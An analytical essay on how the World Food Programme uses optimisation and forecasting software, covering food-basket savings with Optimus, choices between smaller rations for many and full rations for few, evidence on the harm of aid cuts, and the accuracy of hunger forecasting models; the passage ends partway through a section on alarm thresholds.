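In October 2015 WFP's Iraq office asked for a new family food parcel that would provide as many kilocalories as possible from uncertain donations. Peters and colleagues ran hundreds of analyses with the field staff. The old parcel supplied 1,844 kcal a day and cost $13.13 per person per month. The one WFP adopted supplied 1,841 kcal for $11.54, a saving of 12%, and both scored 69% on nutrients. With 800,000 people receiving the parcel, WFP saved $1.3 million a month, and more than $25 million over 2016 and 2017.

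On the two measures, the only loss was three kilocalories per person per day. Baskets with equal scores may still differ in nutrition, since one vitamin can fall while another rises. Peters and colleagues report that recipients liked the changes. They calculate that the savings could have fed another 109,000 people or covered a funding gap, but don't say which happened.

The managers in Yemen wanted to expand from three million people to six million, giving five million of them food and the rest cash or vouchers. They asked the team to keep the same foods and adjust the amounts. The team built a table showing how many people each basket could feed at each level of funding. The current basket would feed four million people for $55 million a month and five million for $70 million. A smaller one, with 80% of the required energy and a nutrient score of 90%, would feed five million for $55 million.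 Optimus calculated the cost of each option, but the managers made the choice. By 2019 the operation was reaching 13 million people.

The third case was a contingency exercise for southern Africa, where the El Niño climate pattern had brought the lowest rainfall in at least 35 years to many areas. The model's plan included buying about 20,000 tonnes of white maize on international markets, more than a quarter of what WFP needed. Argentina and Mexico were the best sources, given the region's limits on genetically modified grain. At current prices, the cheapest plan bought about 30% of all food internationally. That share rose to 40% if local and regional prices increased by 10%, and to 78% if they doubled. Keeping the original plan while prices rose would have cost up to $700,000 a month more than switching. International orders can take two months longer to arrive, so WFP couldn't safely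 wait to see how prices changed.

Optimus's plans are optimal only for the prices and capacities it assumes, which are the best current guesses. It doesn't look for a plan that would still work well if those guesses were wrong. The team had tried adding uncertainty to the model but set that work aside, partly because decision makers found the resulting plans hard to understand.

### Savings at nobody's expense

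Suppose two plans bring the same food to the same people on the same day, but one costs $1 million less. Nobody who eats that food has a reason to prefer the more expensive plan. At the roughly $133 a person in WFP's plan for 2027, the savings would feed about 7,500 more people for a year. This argument doesn't depend on welfare weights or a theory of fairness, because no hungry person gives anything up. I think people who worry about algorithms in aid should accept it. Anyone who rejects such a saving owes an explanation to the people it would have fed.

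South Sudan is the best example of WFP cutting transport costs while improving access for remote people. According to INFORMS's *Towards Zero Hunger with Analytics*, WFP redesigned its supply network there, made better use of the rivers and reopened a barge line from Sudan. It needed fewer airdrops, reached isolated places more easily and saved more than $100 million. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, isn't a neutral judge, because it gave WFP its top prize in 2021. Still, it's easy to believe that replacing planes with barges saved money.

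Peters, Silva and colleagues (2022) report in *UN World Food Programme* that WFP's analytics tools had together saved more than $150 million, enough to support two million people for a year. That is $75 a person. At the 2027 plan's cost per person, the same money would support about 1.1 million. Seven of the paper's ten authors worked at WFP.

SCOUT, the newer tool, works further up the supply chain, covering WFP's central stocks only as far as the country that needs the food. WFP describes it as "optimization AI", which suggests that it uses the same general family of methods as Optimus over a larger area. The WFP Innovation Accelerator's *2025 Highlights* credits SCOUT with saving $6.2 million in 18 months. The WFP project page spreads the same sum over two years, with $2 million in 2024 from replanning the stock of a single commodity in West Africa and $4.2 million in 2025. According to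 the page, planning for an emergency now takes one day, down from two weeks.

These are all WFP's own figures. The project page describes "10 percent efficiency gains" as validated but does not name a validator, and no independent test of SCOUT seems to have been published. Checking the saving would require an estimate of what WFP would have spent without SCOUT, and neither the page nor the *Highlights* explains how WFP made that estimate. The saving is small relative to WFP's budget, so it could easily be real, or it could be the result of favorable grain prices that year.

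The argument that the savings are harmless applies to fewer cases than its supporters might like. In Iraq, all of the savings came from changing the food basket, and the team found no significant savings in the existing supply network. Changing suppliers also differs somewhat from changing routes, because a farmer near the crisis may lose a sale to one in Argentina. Planners can set a minimum share of local purchases in Optimus, and the cheapest plan sometimes favours local food anyway. For other savings, one has to ask whether people are getting the same aid for less money or something slightly different.

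### Half a kilogram of peas

When Peters and colleagues ran the model without food-group limits, it produced daily rations containing half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil. Those baskets met every nutritional requirement at the lowest cost. The team interviewed nutrition experts, wrote down what they called the "unwritten rules" of a sensible basket, and used them to set the model's food-group limits.

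General limits can't capture local cooking. In one analysis, swapping wheat for white maize cut an operation's cost by 26.5% and slightly raised its nutrient score. Peters and colleagues point out that swapping in sorghum or millet makes no sense if people don't know how to prepare it, though it might look equally good on cost and nutrients. The nutrient score also assumes that recipients eat the food, but those who would rather have something else must sell the food to get it, as Leight and Gentilini note in a review of research on cash and food aid.

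Maragno and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, tested whether a program could learn what people like, using a simplified version of the WFP model with Syria as the example. They trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict how palatable a basket is, from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfect), and required every plan to score at least 0.5. A basket made up largely of unmilled wheat scored 0.436 and would have failed. One with more flour, some chickpeas and a little meat scored 0.741.

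The experiment exposed a problem with using predictions inside an optimiser. The program looks for the cheapest basket that passes, which may pass only because the prediction is wrong. One of the better models had a mean squared error of 0.006 on ordinary test baskets but 0.25 on the baskets the optimiser chose with its help, equivalent to being wrong by half of the scale. Maragno and colleagues largely fixed this by keeping plans close to baskets in the training data, which reduced the error to 0.017.

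A simulator generated the 121,589 baskets in that data, and a formula based on advice from WFP experts scored them. No Syrian had rated any of them. The method would work the same way with a real survey. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) reuses the food-aid problem to test newer techniques, and it also uses a neural network to represent people's tastes, with a pass mark of 0.5.

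Cash lets people choose their own food, but a cheaper plan that uses it may also provide less nutrition. In a test with data from Mali, Peters and colleagues let the software choose between food and cash for each location. The cost fell by 13%, from $20.22 to $17.65 per person per month, with 53% of people getting cash. Based on past purchases, the food those people bought scored 73% on average for nutrition, while the food baskets scored 100%. That gives an average of about 86% across everyone, so if the original plan scored 100%, nutrition fell by about as much as cost did. Recipients may well have spent the money on things they needed more, such as medicine, which the score doesn't count, so the lower score alone doesn't show that they were worse off.

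### Can Optimus leave people out?

In the published model, nobody on the list can go without food while others eat. The food arriving at each delivery point has to equal the number of people there times the ration, and everyone of the same type gets the same ration. A bad road can't leave a remote settlement with nothing, as it did under some of the rules in the warehouse example. Peters and colleagues assume that "no beneficiary goes unfed", citing humanity and impartiality, and add that feeding only the people who are conveniently located would be unethical.

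The nutrition target and the food-group minimums rule out a plan that sends no food to anyone. Such a plan would cost nothing and satisfy the equality, since zero food equals any number of people times a ration of zero. If the road to one settlement can carry only a small amount, the shared ration has to shrink for everyone, and if it would have to fall below a minimum, the program has no valid plan. Someone then has to find another route, lower the minimum or change the number of people.

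That number, *n*ᵢ, is an input that the program can't adjust, for technical as well as ethical reasons. Total demand is people times ration, and if both were unknown the model would no longer be linear. So officials first draw up the list of recipients through targeting and prioritisation, and Optimus plans for whoever is on it. Deleting the most expensive delivery point from the input would produce a cheaper plan with a lower cost per person and a perfect nutrient score. The software calculates the full cost of supplying each location, so a manager who is short of money can see which deletion would save the most. The equations wouldn't prevent this, though Peters and colleagues don't report anyone doing it.

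Several groups set the other constraints. The modelling team built in the requirement for equal rations, nutrition experts supplied the food-group limits, and WFP officers enter further conditions on a screen, such as funding restrictions or what recipients will accept. Donors and governments can also impose conditions. Local experts check the resulting plans, and their objections often become constraints in the next run.

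Staff can loosen these limits too. The model's standard rules allow an energy shortfall of at most 10%, but the smaller Yemen basket supplied 80% of the requirement. The team presumably relaxed the rule for that analysis because it had five million people to feed on a budget for four million. The tool has also helped raise more money. According to WFP, an Optimus analysis showed that the diets of refugees in Bangladesh needed fortified cereals, and after seeing it, donors agreed to add $0.50 per person per month.

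## Smaller rations for many or full rations for few

Optimus finds the cheapest way to feed a given number of people, but WFP can't always afford that plan. Country office managers then have to shorten the list of recipients, shrink the ration or end the aid sooner. WFP's June 2025 guidance on prioritisation sets out how to choose. It covers general food aid, whether given as food or cash, and leaves the decision to each office.

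WFP expects offices to look for savings first. A redesigned food basket for refugees in Algeria was 9% cheaper and also better. In Bangladesh's refugee camps, digital registration found enough duplicate records to cut the planned number of recipients by 20%. Once an office has used up such savings, every remaining option means taking food from someone who needs it.

### Breadth, depth and mixtures of the two

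Under a *breadth* approach, everyone stays on the list and gets less. The office can cut each ration, run the programme for fewer months, or rotate aid among communities. WFP suggests breadth where most households are about equally short of food, where the office lacks the data to tell them apart, or where unequal rations could worsen an existing conflict. It is the fastest option, since nobody has to survey households first.

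In 2023, WFP chose smaller rations for all Rohingya refugees in the camps of Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Most people there were highly vulnerable, and WFP doubted that it could pick out the neediest without many mistakes. It lowered everyone's monthly food allowance from $12 to $10 in March and to $8 in June. The most vulnerable got a top-up for fresh food, and WFP switched to fortified rice to replace some of the lost nutrients.

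A *depth* approach keeps the full ration but gives it to fewer households. Those left out get nothing, though they may still be hungry. This approach makes sense where some households are much worse off than others, or where there is too little money to give everyone an adequate ration. The office needs recent data on households, time to use it, and staff to deal with appeals. It also helps if the community agrees that some households can cope better than others.

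WFP uses Ethiopia as its example of depth. The agency planned to help 3.2 million people there in 2024, down from 8 million the year before. Officials use food security assessments to pick the areas and household surveys to draft the criteria. Local committees then check the criteria. A family that meets enough of them goes into a database and receives a QR code to show at the next distribution. The guidance includes no figures on how people no longer covered by the plan fared.

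The third approach is a *hybrid*, with larger rations for the worst off, smaller ones for others and sometimes nothing for the rest. WFP says this is often preferred, though it is also the hardest to run and explain. In South Sudan the agency stopped aid to counties in IPC phase 3, which excluded two million households. It cut rations to 50% of people's needs in phase 4 areas and kept them at 70% where phase 5 conditions persisted. It also reduced distributions to between four and eight a year.

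Recipients can undo any of these choices by sharing. If an office gives full rations to three families out of four and all four share the food equally, each family eats 75% of a ration, just as if the office had given smaller rations to everyone. People told WFP that such sharing is customary in Yemen. Where families share this way, a more accurate list of recipients would do little to change who eats, but WFP would still have to pay for it.

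### The 70% floor

The guidance's floor of 70% of daily needs includes whatever a household can provide for itself, so the ration should cover at least 40% for a household that can meet 30% of its needs and the full 70% for one that has nothing. WFP recommends keeping people at that level for only one to three months, and for no more than one month in places that were in or close to phase 5 during the previous six months.

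This rule also limits how far an office can stretch its money. A household that meets a share *s* of its own needs requires 1 − *s* to be fully fed and 0.7 − *s* to reach the floor. An office that wants to keep everyone on the list therefore needs at least this fraction of the cost of full rations:

lowest funding for breadth = (0.7 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

| Share of needs the household meets itself | Full ration | Smallest ration allowed | Lowest funding for breadth |
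|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

WFP's country plans were 66% short of funds in October 2025, according to an evaluation summary for its board. A food programme with only 34% of the money it needs could keep everyone at the floor only if each household already had about 55% of what it needed. This comparison is rough because the shortfall covers all kinds of programmes. With so little funding, giving everyone in need a smaller ration is hardly an option in the places where people depend most on aid.

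An office that relies on averages can break the rule without noticing. Suppose it finds that households meet 30% of their needs on average and gives everyone the 40% ration. If half the households actually meet 60% of their needs and the other half meet none, the first group is fully fed and the second has only 40%, or 840 kcal a person. This is the practical reason WFP advises giving smaller rations to more households only where those households are in a similar position.

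The guidance is also inconsistent about what the 70% applies to. Its worked example uses 70% of total needs, but a table in the same document uses 70% of the *food gap*, the part a household can't cover by itself. For the household that meets 30% of its needs, the worked example gives a minimum ration of 40%, which brings the household up to 70%. The table gives 70% of the 70% gap, or 49%. The difference is almost 190 kcal per person per day. An experienced officer would probably follow the worked example, but someone turning the guidance into software would have to notice the conflict before they could resolve it.

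An office may go below the floor. WFP recommends trying depth or a hybrid first, and if neither is feasible, the office should alert the agency's nutrition team. Engineers would call the floor a *soft constraint*, meaning a limit that a plan can break with a penalty, and the formal penalty here is having to report it.

### What happens after a cut

The charity World Vision, with WFP's help, tried to measure the harm across 13 countries in *Hunger, Harm, and Hard Choices* (2025). Researchers surveyed 5,178 households between January and April 2025, choosing names at random from lists of people who received the charity's food or cash. The planned sample size was the same in each country. Each household answered eight questions about experiences such as skipping meals, and four or more yeses counted as moderate or severe food insecurity. The researchers then compared households that had lost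 some or all of their aid with those that hadn't, adjusting for country, displacement, household size, disability and a few other factors.

Households with cuts had 5.4 times the odds of being food insecure compared with households without cuts. The report's summary describes this as "5.4 times more likely", a common mistake that overstates the effect. If half of the households without cuts were food insecure, their odds would be 1 to 1. The odds for households with cuts would then be 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. They would be about 1.7 times as likely to be food insecure, which is still a very large difference.

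The survey can't show how much of the difference the cuts caused, because the researchers interviewed each household only once. Agencies may have cut aid in places where people were already getting hungrier, which would make the cuts look more harmful than they were. Agencies may also have removed better-off recipients, which would make cuts look less harmful than they would be for everyone else. World Vision also gives two figures for the share of households with cuts, 45% and 55%, perhaps because it counted different periods or kinds of reduction.

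Before-and-after figures are more convincing, and WFP (2026) collects several in its full evaluation report. Most use the *food consumption score*, which rates a household's recent diet by the variety of foods eaten and how often people ate them. After WFP halved rations in many parts of South Sudan in 2021, the share of assisted refugee households with an acceptable score fell from 63% in 2020 to 21% in 2022. The share rose again in 2023 as food security improved nationally, so rations weren't the only influence. In Chad, a study of refugee camps linked halved rations to more stunting among children aged two to five and more wasting among younger ones.

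In Bangladesh, 90% of refugees had poor or borderline diets by November 2023, up ten percentage points from a few months earlier. According to World Vision, full rations were restored because acute malnutrition had risen markedly. In early 2025, its researchers found that 34% of the households they surveyed in the camps were moderately or severely food insecure, the lowest figure in the study. WFP has since warned that it would have to halve the allowance to $6 unless it found another $81 million by the end of 2025.

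Jordan provides the best comparison between the two kinds of cut. WFP first reduced payments to all refugees receiving aid, and severe food insecurity among them rose from 1% to about 8% in the camps and from around 3% to over 20% outside the camps. In 2024 it removed households whose members were likely to find work, and hunger among those households did not rise significantly. The evaluators conclude that well-informed selection does less harm than cutting everyone's aid. That seems right for Jordan, where WFP had a proxy means test and regularly surveyed people with and without aid. An office without those data, in a place without jobs, might not get the same result.

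A shorter list doesn't guarantee anyone a full ration, either. In northern Uganda, agencies sorted refugees into categories and then, when money ran short, dropped 65% of them. World Vision reports that by April 2025 the most vulnerable were getting 40% of a monthly ration every other month, an average of 20% a month. All the refugee households it surveyed there were food insecure before this cut.

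### Rations too small to work

The evaluation looked at how WFP as a whole had been making these choices. WFP commissioned it from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), an independent research organisation, and the board discussed it in February 2026. According to GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment*, the work covered January 2019 to May 2025 and drew on documents, 301 interviews, discussions with 423 people in affected communities, and a survey of 91 employees in 52 country offices. The team studied five countries on site and two more remotely. A later quality assessment for WFP rated the evaluation satisfactory, at 84%.

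Some of its conclusions rely heavily on the views of people who work in the system. For example, the finding that offices mostly chose suitable methods is based partly on staff members' opinions of their own office. The evidence on rations is stronger because it comes from WFP's distribution data. More than 90% of the general rations that the agency handed out as food in 2023 were nutritionally inadequate, as were 80% in 2024. This is a very poor result for an agency whose mission is to provide life-saving food. However, a ration can fail the test for lack of vitamins or protein as well as energy, so not everyone who received an inadequate ration was short of calories.

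The 2024 improvement was also smaller than it looked. According to WFP's full evaluation report, people received slightly more food per day but for fewer days, and the total per person over the year kept falling. An agency that raised daily rations by 10% but cut the number of days by 20% would report larger daily rations while giving each person 12% less food.

### How counting people rewards thin rations

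For years, WFP measured its success mainly by the number of people it assisted. Suppose an office has 2.1 million kcal to distribute each day. It can give a full 2,100 kcal to 1,000 people, half of that to 2,000, or a quarter to 4,000. The third plan scores four times as high as the first on people reached, but if the recipients have no other food, all 4,000 will starve. Rotation also raises the annual count, because an office that feeds two villages in alternate months can count both.

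The number of people reached is a reasonable measure of how much good food distribution does, as long as rations stay the same size. Once managers can raise the number by shrinking rations, a higher number no longer reliably means more good. Measures tend to become unreliable when people use them as targets, a problem economists call Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

The evaluation doesn't show that any manager cut rations to improve the count. There were better reasons to spread food widely, including the humanitarian principle of helping everyone in need and some communities' preference for sharing. Governments and donors also limit what an office can do. But managers who spread food widely for good reasons also got a better headline figure, while those who gave larger rations to fewer people had to explain the lower count. This incentive makes it hard to know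 how often spreading food widely was the right choice.

WFP has started to report the nutritional adequacy of its rations and the amount of aid per person alongside the count. This is an improvement, and probably better than replacing the count with any single measure. If the agency counted only people who received an adequate ration, offices would have a reason to favour those who are cheapest to bring up to the standard. In the warehouse example, favouring those people left 90 people in settlement C with no food.

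### Missing errors and missing food

When WFP gives full rations to fewer people, it matters much more whether it has chosen the right ones, but its records rarely show whether it has. In the survey for WFP's evaluation, 39% of country offices said they regularly measured inclusion or exclusion errors, but the evaluators could not obtain the data. They also read 42 audit reports and found actual error rates for only one country, Mali. The Nigeria office had not estimated its errors, although it already had survey data it could have used to do so.

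Most of the available figures are for inclusion errors. The error rates are low, but where nearly everyone is hungry, that is weak evidence of good selection. In South Sudan, only 2% of the households chosen for general food aid were food secure when the aid began. But 98% of the households that World Vision surveyed in the country were moderately or severely food insecure, so choosing at random might have done about as well. (The two surveys used different measures and covered different places.) An office that has shortened its list needs to know whether the people it dropped were better off than the people it kept.

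Accuracy also costs money that could have bought food. If an office has $1 million and rations cost $100 each, it can buy 10,000. If a quick selection sends 20% of them to the wrong households, eligible households receive 8,000. If a careful survey costs $100,000 and halves the error rate, the office can afford 9,000 rations, and 8,100 of them reach eligible households. If the survey cost $120,000, eligible households would receive slightly fewer rations than with the quick method. WFP usually can't make this calculation for its own programmes. Error rates are missing, and WFP doesn't track what selection costs, according to slides it presented to its board (WFP, 2026). The evaluators suggest accepting more errors at the start of an emergency and improving the list over time.

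Appeals should catch some mistakes, and lawyers treat them as a basic safeguard, but they can't help a family if the office has kept no food in reserve. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, displaced families who arrive after registration typically wait six months for the next round. In Jordan, some families who appealed after a change of method in 2023 got their aid back, but there was no similar flexibility after the 2024 cuts.

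If an office with 1,000 rations keeps 50 in reserve for appeals, 50 fewer households eat at the first distribution. The office can hand out whatever is left after hearing the appeals, so for stored food the loss is mostly a delay. South Sudan's office already keeps a contingency reserve and adjusts its distribution plans every month, which suggests that a reserve for appeals can work even in a very difficult operation.

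WFP's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026) accepts most of this criticism. The agency promised to issue guidance by September 2026 on measuring errors. It agreed only in part with the recommendation on appeals, arguing that a hotline or complaints desk can pass an appeal on but can't make room on a list. That is a fair point about hotlines, and WFP also promised guidance on planning that leaves room for successful appeals. Whether this works will depend on offices setting aside food or money when their budgets are already too small.

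### The most vulnerable or the greatest number

These problems reflect an unsettled question about WFP's role. The evaluators describe two options. As a provider of last resort, WFP would go to the most vulnerable people in the hardest places and accept the high cost of finding and supplying them. Alternatively, it could try to save and improve as many lives as possible, which would mean paying more attention to cost and combining emergency food with help earning a living in areas of severe hunger. Both aims are respectable, but they lead to different lists of recipients.

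In some countries WFP already practises *hyper-prioritisation*, helping only those it identifies as the most vulnerable among people short of food. This sounds like the first role, but it depends on finding those people. Offices often do this by restricting aid to areas in phase 4 or worse. A WFP review found that 60% of people in phase 4 live in areas with an overall rating of phase 3, so an office that followed this rule strictly would miss most of them.

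Giving full rations to the hungriest people also depends on being able to reach them. In a study of Afghanistan, Haiti, Niger, South Sudan and Uganda, WFP found that funding cuts had started to weaken its ability to help people in phase 5 in remote places that are expensive to serve. When its budget shrinks, an office saves the most money per person by dropping these people.

The agency's strategic plan for 2026–2029 leans towards the first role, promising better aid for fewer people and a focus on those most in need. But WFP's evaluation summary notes that the plan is much vaguer about what to stop doing, such as whether to scale back in middle-income countries like Sri Lanka and Ukraine. As a partial rule, it recommends considering cost-effectiveness when choosing among groups whose need is equally severe. Under that rule, a phase 5 community that WFP can supply only by air would still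 come before a phase 4 community on a good road, but probably after a phase 5 community on the same road.

WFP agreed with this recommendation and with the broader one to state its strategic focus more clearly. The actions it listed are new guidance on the quality of emergency aid, further advice on targeting and more support for country offices. These may well improve individual decisions, but none of them settles which of the two roles WFP should take, so a manager with too little food for everyone will still have to work out which one the agency meant.

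### What software would do with an unclear aim

Today managers and local communities make most of these choices, while software keeps the registers and, in a few countries, calculates vulnerability scores. People can work with an unclear aim because they can adjust it to what they know. In North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WFP kept full rations for displaced people in organised sites because smaller rations would have forced women to leave the sites for food and firewood, at the risk of kidnapping or sexual violence. Software that compared only how much food each household lacked would not have taken that risk into account.

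An optimiser needs an exact objective, so whoever set it up would have to settle the question WFP has left open. Suppose half of 1,000 equal-sized households can meet 60% of their food needs and the other half have no food. The aid available is enough to meet the full needs of 100 households. If the objective is to bring as many households as possible up to the 70% floor, the program starts with the better-off half, because each of those households needs only another 10%. That uses half the aid. The rest brings 71 of the households that had no food up to the floor, for a total of 571, and leaves 429 with nothing.

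If the objective is instead to serve the most vulnerable first, at the same floor, the program feeds 142 destitute households and nobody else. Twice as many households with no food of their own get some, but the total number of households that reach the floor falls by three quarters. If the programmer measures success the old way, by the number of people reached, and treats the floor as the recommendation it is, the program will give all 1,000 households a tenth of a ration each. Any of these programs could go into service described as helping as many vulnerable people as possible.

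A model trained on WFP's past decisions would reproduce their faults, as Kapila warned. Most recent rations in those records were inadequate, and offices rarely wrote down why they chose one approach over another, so the model couldn't distinguish a considered compromise from a response to the headcount. A faulty default in shared software could also spread to dozens of operations before anyone compared the results, while a local manager's mistake affects only one.

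Software could help with the decision if managers ran it with several objectives and looked at who would be left out under each. The Yemen office did something close to this when it used Optimus to calculate how many people different food baskets could feed.

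## Forecasting where hunger will strike

To feed the hungriest areas first, an office has to know where they are, preferably months ahead, because food takes time to buy and ship. WFP's main public tool for this is HungerMap Live, a website it launched in January 2020. The first version covered 94 countries. According to WFP's *About HungerMapLIVE*, that version combined food surveys with data on weather, population, conflict, natural hazards, nutrition and the economy.

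### Estimating hunger without a survey

In many countries, WFP phones households to work out their food consumption scores, and the map shows the share of households in each province whose score is too low. A model estimates that share for provinces without a survey.

The 2022 model is now out of date, but it shows how the method works. It was trained on about 15 years of surveys in 78 countries. Its developers matched each survey result with data from the same place over the previous three months, including conflict deaths, food prices, inflation and rainfall. They added GDP per head, the national undernourishment rate, population density and the last survey result, if there was one. The program then used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

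On the two most recent months of data, the model explained 81% of the variation between places, with an average error of 7 percentage points. A model that used only the last survey result explained 51%. Without an earlier survey, the full model explained 74%, but GDP per head and the undernourishment rate alone explained 66%. Those two are annual national figures, identical for every province in a country, so they can't be used to tell which provinces are hungrier than their neighbours.

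The developers also compared the model's estimates with live phone surveys from August and September 2021, and 44% were within five percentage points of the survey results. In 7.7% of cases, the model estimated that less than 40% of households were badly fed when the surveys found more than 40%. It made the opposite error in only 2.1% of cases, so it missed very hungry areas almost four times as often as it wrongly classified other areas as very hungry.

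A newer study, *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring with spatio-temporal additive Gaussian process models* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026), found a different weakness. It tested XGBoost, the gradient-boosting software WFP uses for HungerMap, by hiding the survey results for some regions of Nigeria and Chad and having the program estimate them. The average error was about 5 points in both countries, which is decent. But XGBoost's 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 25% of the time in Nigeria and 19% in Chad. The researchers' own model was slightly more accurate in Nigeria, and its intervals there almost always contained the true value, but they were 34 points wide on average.

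Kopp and colleagues chose their own inputs and their own way of calculating the intervals, so these results apply to the method more than to WFP's live map. Still, a manager who sees an estimate of 35% for a state will plan differently if the margin is 17 points rather than two.

### A warning in Burhakaba

WFP released version 2.0 of its food alert platform in April 2026. *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (de Bray, 2026) reports that it covers more than 50 countries and draws on the work of over 300 analysts. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) describes the earlier system's 30 models, which forecast food consumption over the next 30 days. The new version adds AI-assisted forecasts of food needs in 16 "hunger hotspots", which WFP developed with Google's support, and a map layer showing whether diets contain enough vitamins and minerals.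 WFP's release gives no accuracy figures for the forecasts, and it reports that the agency's data footprint shrank by 25% in a year, so the new software has less data to work with.

WFP's showcase for HungerMap Live is Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu, Somalia. UN News reports that staff used the map to identify urgent need there, then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. "We knew it prior," said Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in the country.

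This is WFP's own account, and it includes no comparison with a similar district that had no early warning. It also omits how early the warning came and what staff would have done without it. When UN News reported on the district, dangerously malnourished children were filling its medical centres, so the aid didn't arrive in time for everyone. Six million Somalis face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP reaches about one in ten of the people in need. Renk said that better evidence for setting priorities doesn't make the shortage acceptable.

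### Looking months ahead

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) tested longer forecasts on data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. Its models predicted whether an area would be in IPC phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later. They generally beat a forecast that nothing would change, and were about as good at nine months as at three.

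The model's scores varied widely between countries. The main measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks areas that end up in crisis above those that don't. A random ranking scores roughly the share of cases in crisis. In Afghanistan, where the IPC put 90.7% of cases in crisis, the model scored 0.963, but a random ranking would have scored about 0.907. In Nigeria, where crises are rarer, the model scored only 0.429 despite more than 11,000 test cases. That may be a bigger improvement on a random ranking, but a manager there would still face many false alarms or missed crises.

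The models couldn't reliably forecast phase 4 or worse because the data contained too few examples. An office that restricts aid to phase 4 areas needs that forecast.

### Blank spaces and misleading successes

Forecasts depend on data that war makes difficult to collect. The latest UN hotspots report had no recent assessment of Houthi-held Yemen, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*, and aid groups have found the area harder to reach as fighting has spread. Money is also short, and WFP carried out 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, a drop of 30%, according to Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver*. Agencies with small survey budgets also tend to skip places that seem stable, so they can miss a new crisis there.

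A program has to put something in place of missing data, and Machefer and colleagues filled missing displacement figures with zero. Most of those gaps may mean that nobody fled. But if fighting stopped officials from counting the displaced, the model treats the country as if it had no displaced people.

Counts of conflict events were also among the weakest predictors in these models. When the researchers estimated causal effects separately, a surge in such events raised the chance of a crisis three months later by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the database. The level of food prices was the best predictor but had no detectable causal effect. These estimates are only moderately robust to factors the researchers didn't measure. Even so, an agency that mistook the best predictors for the main causes could spend its money on the wrong problem.

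Past aid can also mislead a model. HungerMap's 2022 model mostly avoids the problem Kapila raised because it learned from measured hunger, not past aid decisions, but aid affects those measurements. Suppose drought regularly hits two similar districts, and only the first gets food each time. Its survey results stay normal, so a model without data on aid learns that drought is harmless there. If the agency then stops deliveries because the forecast looks good, people go hungry. And if nobody surveys the second district, its hunger never enters the training data.

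Even an accurate estimate for a province doesn't show where in the province hungry people live. If 800,000 people live in towns where 5% are badly fed, and 200,000 live in camps where 80% are, the provincial figure is 20%. A province where every community is at 20% looks the same on the map. An agency that selects whole areas for aid might well pass over the camps.

### Do official figures understate hunger?

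Models trained on IPC phases also learn any mistakes in them. In each country, a committee of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions weighs the evidence in private and agrees how many people are in each phase. An area counts as phase 3 once at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. Many donors and aid officials suspect that committees inflate the numbers to attract money.

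Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, found that committees were undercounting hunger rather than padding the figures. In nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, 46% more areas than expected were just below the 20% line. Padding would have put an unusual number of areas at or just above it.

For 1,849 assessments, the researchers also had the survey results that the committees had used. They averaged the hunger indicators in each one and got 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the committees had counted 226.9 million. The official figures may therefore have missed more than one in five. (Both totals count some people several times, because committees assessed the same places repeatedly, so the missing 66 million can't simply be added to the global hunger figure.)

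Caution around the 20% line accounts for only about 6.5% of the gap. Undercounting was worse where the indicators disagreed. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks this is because committees worry about accusations of exaggeration. "When in doubt, they undercount," she says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*.

The study can't prove that the committees were wrong, because nobody can observe acute hunger directly and a simple average of indicators may be wrong too. A committee might know that one indicator is misleading locally, or that aid is on its way. But the result held when the researchers dropped any single indicator, and expected aid seemed to explain little of the gap in Afghanistan, the one country where they could check. They found no undercount for phase 4 and above.

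A forecasting model trained on these classifications would probably reproduce the same caution, and it would look accurate when researchers tested it against the same committees' later decisions.

### The months without FEWS NET

The other main source of such classifications is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government created in 1985. On 27 January 2025, during the freeze on American foreign aid, its contractor received an order to stop work. Two days later the website went offline, as Context reports in *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts*. The US Geological Survey put some information online, but its programme manager told Context that this was "in no way a replacement". FEWS NET relaunched in June, with full coverage to follow over several months.

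Ethiopia was especially exposed because its government had expelled the IPC in 2021, so the shutdown left the country without either system. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, told Michigan Public (2025) that Ethiopia was on the brink of a major food crisis and lacked good enough data.

Coverage was incomplete again in 2026. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August outlook and had published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior aid official, suspects the administration didn't want a record of the damage from its cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access and policy priorities, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September.

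Software could probably bridge a short gap in human assessments. When Machefer and colleagues withheld the previous assessment from models built to handle missing data, performance fell by at most 7 points. But those models had already learned from years of human assessments. In *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, FEWS NET staff told Ferris that governments and agencies keep asking why they don't use AI for everything. A government that used AI for everything would stop producing the assessments that the models learn from, and would have no independent way to notice when the models went wrong.

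### When to raise the alarm

Forecasts often come as probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely a crisis must be before the agency acts. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed crisis costs *M*. If the probability of a crisis is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

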